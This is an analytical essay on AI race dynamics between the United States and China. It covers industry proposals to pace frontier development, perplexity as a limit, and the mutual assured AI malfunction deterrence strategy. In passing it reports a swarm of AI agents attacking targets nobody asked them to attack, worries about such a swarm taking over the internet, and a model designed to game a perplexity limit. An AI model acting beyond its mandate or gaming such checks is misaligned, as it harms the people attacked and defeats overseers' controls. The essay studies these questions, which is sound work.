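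Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). By then many Americans were describing a race with China to superintelligence that would give the winner a decisive advantage. He found little evidence that the Chinese government had been racing, since its policies put more weight on using AI throughout the economy. He feared that Americans could draw China into the race by acting as though it had already joined.

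The race game explained earlier shows why this is possible. Writing about a race can change two numbers in the game: how likely a government thinks its rival is to hold back, and how much it values racing alone. Suppose each government is 85% confident that the other will hold back, and values racing alone at 3. Both then hold back. They still do if their confidence falls to 75%, or if the value of racing alone rises to 3.5. But if both changes happen together, restraint is worth 3.0 and racing about 3.1, so both governments race. An author who says that China is racing and that the winner will dominate the world can lower the first number and raise the second.

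Others reply that the rivalry existed before any of these essays appeared, and much of the record supports them. In 2017 the Chinese government announced that it wanted China to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the restrictions a year later. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, told journalists in 2023 that he intended to build AGI. On this view, Aschenbrenner was reporting a contest that cautious people preferred not to mention, and silence would only have left Americans less prepared.

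These facts show that the two countries were competing over AI, but not that the Chinese state was sprinting towards superintelligence in 2024. One founder's ambition doesn't establish that there was a national programme. So the critics seem to be right that several American authors overstated what they knew about China. But neither of Ó hÉigeartaigh's papers traces a Chinese decision to an American essay, so they don't show that the overstatement changed anything in Beijing. Chip restrictions were already in force, and China might have stepped up its efforts even if nobody had written about AGI. In that case, the essays would not count as self-fulfilling.

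### What governments did afterwards

American policy moved towards what the essays had recommended. In October 2024, two weeks after *Machines of Loving Grace*, President Biden signed a memorandum on keeping the United States ahead in AI for national security. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*. On 24 November 2025, a year after the Commission's report, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an order that compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project.

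Each of these steps has explanations other than the essays' influence. Biden had already told officials to draft his memorandum in an executive order of October 2023, eight months before Aschenbrenner published his essay. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones, and Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. That release probably did more to spread the language of racing than any essay.

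The Genesis Mission also differs from what the Commission wanted. Trump's order told the Department of Energy to combine its national laboratories' supercomputers with the government's scientific data, and to train AI models that would speed up research. The order did not aim to build AGI or take over the work of private companies. The department had proposed a similar programme in July 2024, four months before the Commission reported. The comparison with the Manhattan Project may have come from the Commission, but the department grew out of that project and would probably have thought of the comparison on its own.

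Showing influence would take evidence like that sought by the BDM interviewers in Moscow, such as drafts or decision-makers' recollections. Vance's remark is a small piece of such evidence, showing that one of these texts reached the top of the government. MacKenzie would call that generic performativity at most.

### Calls to slow down in 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei asked the industry to slow down, two years after proposing that democracies scale up quickly. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that a swarm like that could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

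He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

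Unlike Aschenbrenner, Amodei runs an AI company, so when he writes that it will admit evaluators, he can make the statement true himself. He would also lose something by breaking his word. The evaluators could change what rivals expect, because each company would have better grounds for believing that the others were keeping their promises. Amodei called admitting evaluators the key step for making any commitment verifiable.

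Amodei openly said how he hoped his example would spread. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which followed in November, described a "Race to the Top" in which companies copy one another's good practices to compete for staff and customers. He asks people who join Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He wrote that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. This argument is modestly self-fulfilling, since the more people believe that responsibility attracts talent, the more companies gain by being responsible. The evidence is Amodei's own recollection, and he has an interest in the conclusion.

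Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubted that the industry should police itself at all. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for the race to slow down. The leading company has the least to lose if everyone slows down together, so competitors have reason to examine the terms closely. But Karpf also reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk had responded favourably, which is some evidence that they did not see the proposal merely as a way to protect Anthropic's lead.

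Amodei has been less accommodating towards China. In a January 2026 essay quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), he wrote that there was "no reason to give a giant boost to their AI industry" in the critical years ahead. In November he still wanted the United States to maintain export controls while seeking Chinese cooperation on safety. This position keeps the 2024 plan for a democratic lead and adds a slower pace. A Chinese official could reasonably read it as an invitation for China to slow down while it is behind.

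On 29 September, about two weeks after the first essay, six AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) that included independent audits (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). Amodei later wrote that the accord's steps were similar to his own. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The audits resemble Amodei's first step, but pressing ahead is nearly the opposite of his main request.

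OpenAI then suggested a way to measure the pace. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), published on 22 November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He released OpenAI's own figures, knowing they would help competitors. He wanted companies to agree on limits and not to cross each one until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. In *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), the German site KIberblick presented the idea as an answer to a question Amodei had left open. Pachocki himself linked to Amodei's essay.

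Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman turned this into a general principle on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and that developers should have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. Downes (2026), in a comment with the same title, called the statement a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

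Four days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's figures too. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) he said he was "responding in kind". No essay from 2024 or 2025 left evidence this direct that it had changed what a competitor did. But a company gives up far less by publishing a graph than by holding back a model, and Kaplan had serious objections to using the measure as a limit.

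### Is perplexity a focal point?

A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and gives a probability to each token that might come next. Perplexity summarizes how much probability it gave to the tokens that actually came next, and lower is better. If it gave one of them a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8, its perplexity over the two is 4, because on average it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Researchers usually quote the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. KIberblick reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on a sample of OpenAI's own code, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.7.

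Schelling's players needed an answer that was prominent and unique. Perplexity is prominent among AI researchers. Developers train their models to reduce it during pretraining, the first stage of training, so they all measure it already. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, called it "a natural metric" for limits (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). It has also stayed useful longer than most tests of ability, which models soon master.

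A model's loss per token depends on which text it has to predict and on how its developer divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, but one divides it into 250 tokens and the other into 200. If the first has a loss of 1.0 per token, the second has a loss of 1.25, because the same total uncertainty is spread over fewer tokens. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that a third party could fix much of this fairly easily by testing every company's models on the same data. Larsen and Lifland also co-wrote *AI 2027*.

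Even with a common scale, the companies would have to agree on a number. The two army commanders in Schelling's puzzle could stop at the river because it was the only one. Perplexity is continuous, so there is no more reason to choose a limit of 0.50 than one of 0.49. Limits that are meant to evolve have a further weakness, because everyone knows that each will eventually be replaced.

The present level is the most obvious place to stop, and Larsen and colleagues analyse a version of the proposal in which companies train nothing with a lower perplexity for at least a few months. But it is unclear which model sets the present level. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI has an unreleased model that is more advanced than its public ones. A limit set at the unreleased model would let OpenAI keep its gains and give others room to catch up, while one set at the best public model would make OpenAI shelve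 its newest work. Each company would prefer a different limit. In the experiment by Crawford and colleagues, a difference of ten cents was enough to spoil coordination on an otherwise obvious answer. Company executives can talk to each other, which the students in the experiment could not, but they also have far more than five dollars at stake.

Limiting this number might also fail to limit models' capabilities. Kaplan objects that it misses much of what makes models capable. After pretraining, developers improve their models with reinforcement learning, which rewards them for good answers, and perplexity does not reflect this stage. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of general capability. According to Mowshowitz, pretraining loss barely changed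 in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit set at GPT-4's level in 2023 would therefore have stopped very little of the progress that followed.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much a limit on pretraining would slow AI progress. He found that, among models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity became more capable over time at about 52% of the overall pace (margin of error 35% to 75%). If that also holds for the leading companies, a limit could at most cut the speed of progress roughly in half. Ivanov is unsure that it does, since companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else. Kaplan also objects that a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which brings alignment problems of its own.

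Larsen and colleagues also warn that companies could game the measure. Their example is a model that never uses the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite because it gives Z a probability of zero, so it would comply with any limit. Auditors would notice a trick that crude, but they might have more trouble with a company that changed its training method for reasons that could be legitimate.

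A limit could become harder to keep the longer it lasted. Companies would keep discovering better training methods but not use them, so a company that broke the agreement after a year could leap ahead, while one that broke it after a week would gain little. In the race game, the value of racing alone would rise steadily until restraint no longer made sense, however much the companies trusted each other. Larsen and colleagues would therefore like to limit research on training methods too. They still support the proposal as it stands, because they think a flawed standard would gain some time and companies could improve it later.

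Pachocki did not say who would judge whether a company had kept to the limit, but Larsen and colleagues consider a reasonable third party essential. An evaluator that all the companies trusted could also solve the problem of choosing a number by proposing one, much as the sign on the wall singled out a letter in Schelling's example. This would work only if the number were close enough to what each company could accept and no rival evaluator proposed a different one.

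## How far does mutual assured AI malfunction depend on being believed?

Aschenbrenner treated sabotage by a losing China as a danger that an American lead would have to overcome. In March 2025 three Americans, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, published a strategy built on the same threat. *Superintelligence Strategy* introduced mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then the head of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. The other two parts of their strategy, keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and strengthening American industry and armed forces, are more conventional.

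### Why a state would sabotage a rival's AI

The argument starts with a state whose rival is about to build superintelligence. A rival that keeps control of it could develop new weapons faster than anyone else and might even escape nuclear deterrence. In *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), a podcast interview from later that month, Hendrycks gave the examples of AI finding hidden submarines or designing an effective missile defence. If the rival loses control, the AI could endanger every country, including the rival's own allies. The state therefore has reason to fear the project either way. A promise to use the AI peacefully would not help much. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, point out that such a promise from the United States would not reassure Russia.

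"Superintelligence Strategy" expects the danger to come from an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. Hendrycks told Frazier, the interviewer, that OpenAI had about 200 researchers. A company whose AI could do their work might run 100,000 copies of it, each at 100 times human speed. A lead of a few months could then grow until nobody could close it, so a state could not safely wait for its rival to finish. Hendrycks and Khoja still expect the process to last months or years, which would leave time to notice it and respond.

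The next step in the argument is that large AI projects are easy to disrupt. They depend on billions of dollars' worth of chips, in data centres too big and hot to hide easily underground. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most companies guard their secrets poorly, that the supply of advanced chips is fragile, and that fixing these weaknesses would take time and slow a company down.

One alarmed and capable rival is therefore enough to stop a project. *Superintelligence Strategy* concludes that a government that understands this will not bid for dominance, because it will expect to fail.

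MAIM's name alludes to MAD, in which a state threatens to punish an attack after it has happened. MAIM instead relies on the threat to stop a project before it succeeds, which Hendrycks and Khoja compare to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme. A leader deterred in this way holds back because they expect the project to be stopped, as an attacker might when facing a fortified border.

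### Keeping the sabotage limited

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes an escalation ladder with four main rungs: espionage, covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical strikes. It proposes that governments make the ladder clear to each other, so that each recognizes a mild response as mild.

They also propose that countries build their AI data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would do little harm to civilians. Hendrycks called this "city avoidance", the idea McNamara had put to Moscow in 1962. Governments would distinguish projects that threaten other states from ordinary commercial AI and let rivals see enough to check. Inspectors could help, and some might be AI systems that reported only whether a site was complying.

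Some of these measures would require states to stay vulnerable on purpose. Hendrycks told Frazier that he did not want American companies to try to secure their secrets against a superpower, because doing so would take years, deprive them of foreign talent and make the standoff less stable. He cited as a precedent the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other's aircraft inspect their territory. The ABM Treaty likewise kept each side exposed to retaliation.

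*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) presents the standoff as a temporary one, meant to postpone superintelligence until the major powers can develop it slowly together, under joint supervision and with an agreement to share the benefits. But the standoff could also break down before then. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that chips and training methods would keep improving, and that a dangerous project might eventually no longer need a data centre big enough for rivals to find.

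### Which claims need believers?

*Superintelligence Strategy* says in its abstract that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture" facing the AI superpowers. Taken alone, this is a claim about the world in March 2025, and its truth didn't depend on what anyone thought of the paper. But the paper also says that MAIM can stabilize relations without long treaty negotiations, and here it sets a large condition, because "all that is necessary is that states collectively recognize their strategic situation". It adds that each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads a cyberattack on an AI project and escalates needlessly.

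These statements are compatible if the situation can exist before anyone recognizes it. MAD likewise involved both the weapons and the belief in them. Some of the main claims in *Superintelligence Strategy* depend on belief much more than others.

| Claim | What it depends on | Would it hold if nobody read the paper? |
|---|---|---|
| A rival's superintelligence would endanger other states | How powerful and controllable the AI turns out to be | Yes, if it is true at all |
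| Large AI projects are easy to disrupt | Where the chips are and how well companies protect them | Yes, for as long as those facts last |
| A threatened state would choose sabotage | Whether its leaders see the danger, and what sabotage would cost them | Yes, if their own analysts reach the same conclusion |
| A leading state will hold back | Whether its leaders expect sabotage | Only if they learn to expect it in some other way |
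| Nobody will mistake sabotage for the start of a wider war | Whether each side knows what the other understands by it | Only if governments explain it to each other |
| Remote data centres and inspections will keep the peace | Whether governments agree to them | Only if someone else persuades them |

The word "already" fits the second row best, because data centres were large and exposed in March 2025 whether or not any government had read *Superintelligence Strategy*. It fits the fourth row poorly, because the paper offers little evidence that any government was holding back for fear of sabotage.

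Elsewhere in the paper they are more cautious, writing that the world is "already approaching" a dynamic like MAD and that the regime is only "potentially stable". Hendrycks told Frazier that he was describing "where the world might be at later" and that he did not think China had been considering this sort of sabotage. If he was right, there was not yet a Chinese threat that could deter anybody, though China might later notice the opportunity for sabotage.

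By September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja were calling the default situation "unstructured preemption" and using "MAIM" mostly to mean the deterrence that could replace it. This version is easier to defend. States may well be inclined to sabotage a dangerous rival without having announced it, but the deterrence Hendrycks and Khoja describe works only if states send signals and their rivals receive them.

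Authors would have used the stronger wording whether they wanted to spread a belief or simply thought the claim was true, so readers can't infer their intentions from it.

### A prediction and a recommendation

In December 2025 Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, published *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, which separates two conclusions that he thought critics of the original MAIM paper had confused. The first, which he calls descriptive MAIM, is the prediction that sabotage or the threat of it will keep the United States from developing superintelligence on its own. The second, normative MAIM, is the claim that the safest likely path is for the United States and China to advance slowly together under a continuing threat of sabotage, and that people who care about the outcome should try to bring this about. Delaney assumes for simplicity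 that the United States leads and China threatens, but he notes that the roles could be reversed and that Russia might have more reason for sabotage than China.

He breaks the prediction into three premises and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence (70%).
- China will then carry out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months (60%).
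- The United States will then back down instead of risking a world war (60%).

Multiplying them gives about 25%. The figures are one researcher's judgement, but they are useful for showing how much of even the descriptive claim is about what each country believes. The first premise is about what China will expect. The second depends partly on how China expects the Americans to respond, and the third on whether the Americans take China's threats seriously. Delaney mentions that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing.

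All of these beliefs could come from sources other than *Superintelligence Strategy*. Delaney expects Chinese intelligence to follow American AI projects closely. He is less sure that it will foresee their consequences, because predicting the effects of an unprecedented technology is harder than spying on it. He also thinks influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's methods will lead to superintelligence.

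Delaney's second premise is about sabotage that China carries out, so his 25% includes futures in which the threat deterred nobody and only the damage slowed the Americans down. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also suggests that a regime of mutual assured AI malfunction may be the default. It says countries might escalate by actually sabotaging each other, or the threat alone might lead them to police themselves. Actual sabotage could make the prediction that nobody will get superintelligence alone come true without any help from a text, so a text can make that prediction self-fulfilling only through the threat.

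*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites three historical cases: Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These cases support the claim that states will sabotage a project they fear, but they are weak evidence that the prospect of sabotage deters anyone. All three targets had gone ahead with their projects, and North Korea built nuclear weapons.

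Whether to want such a regime is a separate question. Delaney thinks the answer depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe with and without extra time, and how good a future shared with China would be. Someone could find the prediction convincing but the prospect appalling, or think the regime unlikely but still want it, and so have a reason to make it more likely.

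For people who prefer MAIM to an American race, one of Delaney's policy options is to make China more aware of the risks of racing and more concerned about them. He openly suggests that MAIM could become a truer description if more people believed it. For people who prefer the race, he suggests nearly the opposite, persuading China that the United States does not plan to crush it.

### What everyone would have to believe

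Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, also distinguished the claim that MAIM is the default from the proposal that governments should pursue an improved version. He found the claim strange, because MAIM "essentially requires common knowledge". In his view, everyone must take superintelligence seriously and be confident that at least one other major player does too, that another state will escalate to stop any bid for it, and that the escalation will either succeed or end in total war. If any of these beliefs is missing, he wrote, there is no MAIM, just as there would have been no MAD.

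Mowshowitz worried most about a threat that is "real but not believed". States have seldom launched preventive attacks, even when doing so made strategic sense, so a government might reasonably bet that nobody would stop it. He thinks North Korea made that bet about its nuclear weapons and won. He also expected governments to be tempted to ignore the approach of superintelligence, because it is much harder to recognize than work on a bomb.

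*Against racing to AGI* makes much the same argument, that "key stakeholders have to already believe in MAIM for MAIM to work." As in nuclear crises, there is always a danger that someone has not received the message.

On the day the paper came out, the journalist Robert Wright pointed out in *Mutually Assured AI Malfunction* that each government also has to know what frightens the other. Wright suspects that China finds American restrictions on chip exports, which all three authors support, more threatening than Washington realizes. If so, the United States could provoke sabotage with a step it considered harmless, even if every official in both countries had read the paper and agreed with it.

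Mowshowitz lists more conditions than one-way deterrence needs. A leading state will hold back if it thinks at least one capable rival is alarmed enough to act and will probably succeed. The rival does not have to know that the leader thinks so.

Common knowledge matters more once sabotage begins. Suppose a Chinese cyberattack halts an American training run. American officials may stop at a protest if they know that China regards the attack as a limited response to a dangerous project, but otherwise they may think a war has started. Doubt about how Washington would interpret an attack can also weaken the threat beforehand, because it gives Chinese officials a reason not to launch one, and American officials who know about that hesitation have less to fear from racing.

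Mutual assured AI malfunction might fail even if everyone believed in it. Wildeford objects in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that it lacks a red line as clear as a nuclear attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* is about how hard it is to see what a rival is doing.

### When can publication change the threat?

In the leader-and-rival game, the leader gains 10 by racing unhindered, loses 10 if the rival sabotages the project, and gets 0 by holding back. The rival loses 8 if it lets the leader win and 5 if it sabotages the project. Since a rival with these payoffs already does better by sabotaging, publishing the argument for MAIM can at most inform the leader.

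Delaney's estimates for his first two premises together imply a 42% chance of effective sabotage (0.7 × 0.6). With the payoffs above, racing is then worth 10 − 20 × 0.42, or 1.6, so the leader races. If China became more alarmed and the first estimate rose from 70% to 90%, the chance of sabotage would be 54% and racing would be worth −0.8. The leader would then hold back if it knew that China had become more alarmed. Publication could also help the leader learn this, because American officials can see whether Chinese officials are discussing a public text. The payoffs are invented, so the example shows only that a moderate change in belief could change the leader's decision.

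Publication can change what the rival does if the rival has not yet understood its own position. Suppose it believes there is only a 50% chance that it would lose 8 if the leader succeeded. Its expected loss from doing nothing is 4, which is less than the 5 it would lose by sabotaging the leader, so it does not act. If a text persuades it that the chance is 75%, its expected loss from doing nothing rises to 6 and sabotage becomes the better choice. The text has then helped to create the threat it describes, without anyone bluffing or making a commitment. This is the clearest way *Superintelligence Strategy* could be self-fulfilling, but it requires that people in the rival's government read the paper.

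However, the leader can read the same text. Suppose it learns that superintelligence would be worth 20 to it instead of 10, while it would still lose 10 if sabotaged. The expected value of racing is now 20(1 − *q*) − 10*q*, or 20 − 30*q*, where *q* is the chance of sabotage, so the leader holds back only if that chance is above two thirds. At 60%, it would have held back before, but now it expects to gain 2 and races. Explaining how much power superintelligence would bring therefore gives the rival a stronger reason to sabotage the leader, and gives the leader a stronger reason to race despite that risk. Nobody knows which effect would be larger in practice.

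*Against racing to AGI* argues for restraint on different grounds. It doubts that any country could get far enough ahead to dominate the rest, partly because rivals could steal the leader's models. In its version of the race game, these doubts lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as the value of mutual restraint, so racing is no longer the better choice when the other side holds back. Like Ó hÉigeartaigh, it also warns that one country's racing could draw the other in. A government convinced that no country could dominate would be less eager to race, but it would also see less need to sabotage anyone who did. The two arguments for restraint therefore weaken each other to some extent, because MAIM depends on governments believing that winning the race would be decisive.

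### Whom did the authors address?

Hendrycks told Frazier that the paper came out when it did because AI was improving so quickly that it might become a much more prominent issue by the middle of 2025, and he wanted "at least something lying around" when people asked what to do. He also thought China had come too close for the United States to rely on racing ahead with a Manhattan Project, a plan he considered extremely escalatory. The week before the interview, he explained the paper to people in Washington's Eisenhower building, where many White House staff work. He said the main task was "socializing it", so that officials would already understand the idea when they needed it.

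His organizations also addressed American officials. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* recommended a longer, expert version of the paper to policy professionals. Varun Krovi, director of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, called the paper "a call to action" in the fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety's Superintelligence Strategy paper* and urged policymakers to carry it out. The fund then recommended the three parts of the strategy to the Trump administration for its AI Action Plan. Krovi was not one of the paper's authors, so his statement is evidence of how the fund used the paper, not of why they wrote it.

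The authors did not claim in any of these statements to be writing for Beijing or trying to make MAIM true by describing it. Hendrycks and Khoja do define deterrence as shaping other people's perception of risk, but they recommend that governments do this, through talks, warnings and, if those fail, early escalation. Hendrycks expected advances in AI to convince more decision-makers that it would soon be very powerful. On that account, decision-makers would be persuaded mostly by seeing AI advance, and the paper would give them a plan.

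If the United States is in the lead, as Delaney assumes, it makes sense to write for Washington, because American officials are the ones who have to be deterred. Dulles and McNamara wanted Moscow to believe in an American threat, whereas Hendrycks and his co-authors were telling Americans about a threat from abroad. They also asked Washington to prepare threats of its own, and Hendrycks wanted the United States to get better at spying on foreign AI projects and disrupting them.

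Washington has good reason to believe the claim in "Superintelligence Strategy" that American data centres are exposed, because American officials can check this for themselves. But three Americans' prediction of how China would act is weak evidence, and a Chinese official's statement or an actual attack would be far more convincing. When critics doubted that governments would see the danger in time, Hendrycks and Khoja answered that we should assume Chinese analysts are as alert to it as American ones. They may be, but the whole threat depends on that assumption.

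In September 2026, the prominent American economics writer Noah Smith thought this belief was still missing. His *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026) called for making China "properly scared", eighteen months after Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had described MAIM as already in place.

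## Would mutual assured AI malfunction hold if every government believed in it?

Suppose China did become "properly scared", Washington knew it, and every other capable government also accepted the argument for MAIM. Objections about what governments expect of each other would then lose much of their force. Objections about what spies can find out, how fast AI can improve and how much damage sabotage does would remain, because agreement would not change those facts. Wide belief could also make some problems worse, because a government that thinks a rival's success would ruin it has more reason to act on a false alarm.

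### Red lines and norms

David Abecassis, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compared MAIM with seven conditions for successful deterrence in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). MIRI is a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development. The first three conditions concern the red line: a state must be unable to take the unwanted action without crossing the line, and its rivals must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly. The rivals also need the ability and the will to respond, and the response must harm the state more than crossing the line would benefit it. Finally, the state must take such harm into account. Abecassis thought the red line was MAIM's main weakness.

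A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States could take one step after another without giving China an obvious moment to intervene, a tactic known as salami slicing. If the red line were a particular ability, even the developer would find it hard to tell when a model had crossed it. As Abecassis notes, a model that is better at programming is probably also better at AI research, and developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do.

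Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a red line can deter without being precise. American generals have indicated that they would respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Delaney makes the same point about Russian aircraft. Nobody has specified what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that no NATO country would ever do so.

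Ambiguity about where the line is works much better if the leading state is sure that a line exists. Suppose superintelligence is ten steps away, and the leader is certain that its rival will sabotage it at one of them but thinks each is equally likely. The first step carries a 10% risk. Each step that passes without a response leaves fewer places where the line could be, so the risk rises until sabotage is certain at the tenth. If the leader instead thinks there is a 50% chance that the rival will never act, the first step carries a 5% risk, and each step without a response makes the leader more confident that the rival never will. After nine such steps, the risk of the tenth is only about 9%. Wide belief in MAIM would therefore do a lot to discourage salami slicing, even if governments never agreed on where the line was.

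Shared belief could also change what counts as a provocation. Wildeford and Delaney observe that training an AI model is currently normal, while firing missiles at a data centre is not. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to adapt as officials come to understand the danger. Norms consist largely of shared expectations, so Wildeford and Delaney's objection would mostly disappear if every government accepted the argument for mutual assured AI malfunction.

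The power grid example poses a problem for MAIM, though. Wildeford and Delaney cite a similar American threat, from the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, as a reason China might not dare to launch a cyberattack on an American AI project. If a vague nuclear threat protects the grid, it may protect the data centres too. Washington could exempt limited sabotage of dangerous AI projects from the threat, but that would tell its adversaries which attacks on American soil it would tolerate.

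Hendrycks and Khoja reject some other comparisons with nuclear deterrence. Retaliation requires the victim to know who attacked and to have weapons left to respond, whereas sabotage disrupts a project even if nobody knows who did it. This answers the objection that attacks might be hard to attribute. But Hendrycks and Khoja also suggest that, if other communication fails, early escalation can show a rival that it has crossed a line. Anonymous sabotage is a poor way to send that message because engineers may blame a software fault, and sabotage clear enough to be traced invites retaliation.

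### Watching a rival's project

Jason Ross Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers, doubts that governments could observe each other's AI projects well enough. They can count chips and photograph data centres, but progress also depends on better algorithms and more efficient use of data, which are much harder to see. DeepSeek spent considerably less on its R1 model than American companies did on comparable models, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said its release in January 2025 surprised them. Rival governments would also have to watch at least a dozen American developers working on advanced models. A spy who learns enough to judge how close a project is to superintelligence has probably also learned something worth stealing, so monitoring is hard to distinguish from theft.

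A government might miss a breakthrough, or it might mistake a national cloud computing service for a bid for dominance. Belief in MAIM would make such false alarms more dangerous. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is close to superintelligence, and that intelligence agencies raise the alarm in 90% of real cases and 10% of harmless ones. In 1,000 such situations there would be 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so an alarm would be right only 32% of the time.

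In the sabotage game explained earlier, the rival loses 8 if the leader succeeds and 5 if it sabotages the leader. It should therefore sabotage only if it is at least 62.5% sure that the leader will otherwise succeed, and an alarm that is right 32% of the time is not enough. If the rival reads a text and comes to believe that it would lose 20 from the leader's success, the threshold falls to 25%. It will then attack on the same alarm, which is false about two times in three.

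Leaders who expect sabotage also have more reason to hide their work. Arnold expects secrecy and disinformation on both sides, and fears that each side might strike first because it expects the other to.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information raises the risk of conflict, but they blame the race to superintelligence, which would frighten governments even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They want talks, inspections and a ladder of mild responses to prevent uncontrolled pre-emption. This is a fair defence of their proposals, but it assumes that governments would become just as frightened without reading about MAIM. Michael Mazarr of RAND thinks they are not yet that frightened. He writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual competition.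 A text that spread the fear before inspections were in place could leave both countries in more danger.

Getting the inspections may be difficult too. *Superintelligence Strategy* says the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state would need inspections to find out whether its rival had crossed the line that would trigger sabotage. It could instead threaten something it can already see, such as ordinary AI projects, but he compares this to blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states will not rush to accept inspections without a strong reason, and that deterrence could begin with espionage and develop into verification. They are probably right that governments can see enough of today's large data centres to make a start, but the leverage would be weakest against small or hidden projects, where inspections matter most.

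In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated in the American military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts that an analyst at Special Operations Command had generated the report with a language model, and that forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship. The military "swung into action", according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), but the operation did not go ahead. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* described the report as "entirely false".

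Biddle's title overstates the case, since intercepting a ship would not necessarily have led to war. But the incident, though unrelated to MAIM, was the kind of false positive Arnold worries about, and it nearly led to the use of force against a nuclear power's ship. If the report had described a secret Chinese project on the verge of superintelligence, officials who believed in MAIM might have thought they had no time to check it. Such errors could become more common if intelligence agencies use language models to assess foreign AI projects.

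### A red line at automated research

The clearest red line that Hendrycks and Khoja propose is an intelligence recursion. Abecassis objects that this is about the last point at which anyone could react, and that some people think a recursion could move too quickly for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to leave time for a response, but add that if it did not, inspections could help states enforce an earlier line.

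*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes the problem using breakout time, the time a country would need to advance secretly from a permitted level of AI to a dangerous one. Rivals have to detect and stop the attempt within that time. Once AI can automate AI research, breakout times may be very short even with limited computing power. Countries might then have to delete their most capable systems and go back to weaker ones, which would be difficult to verify.

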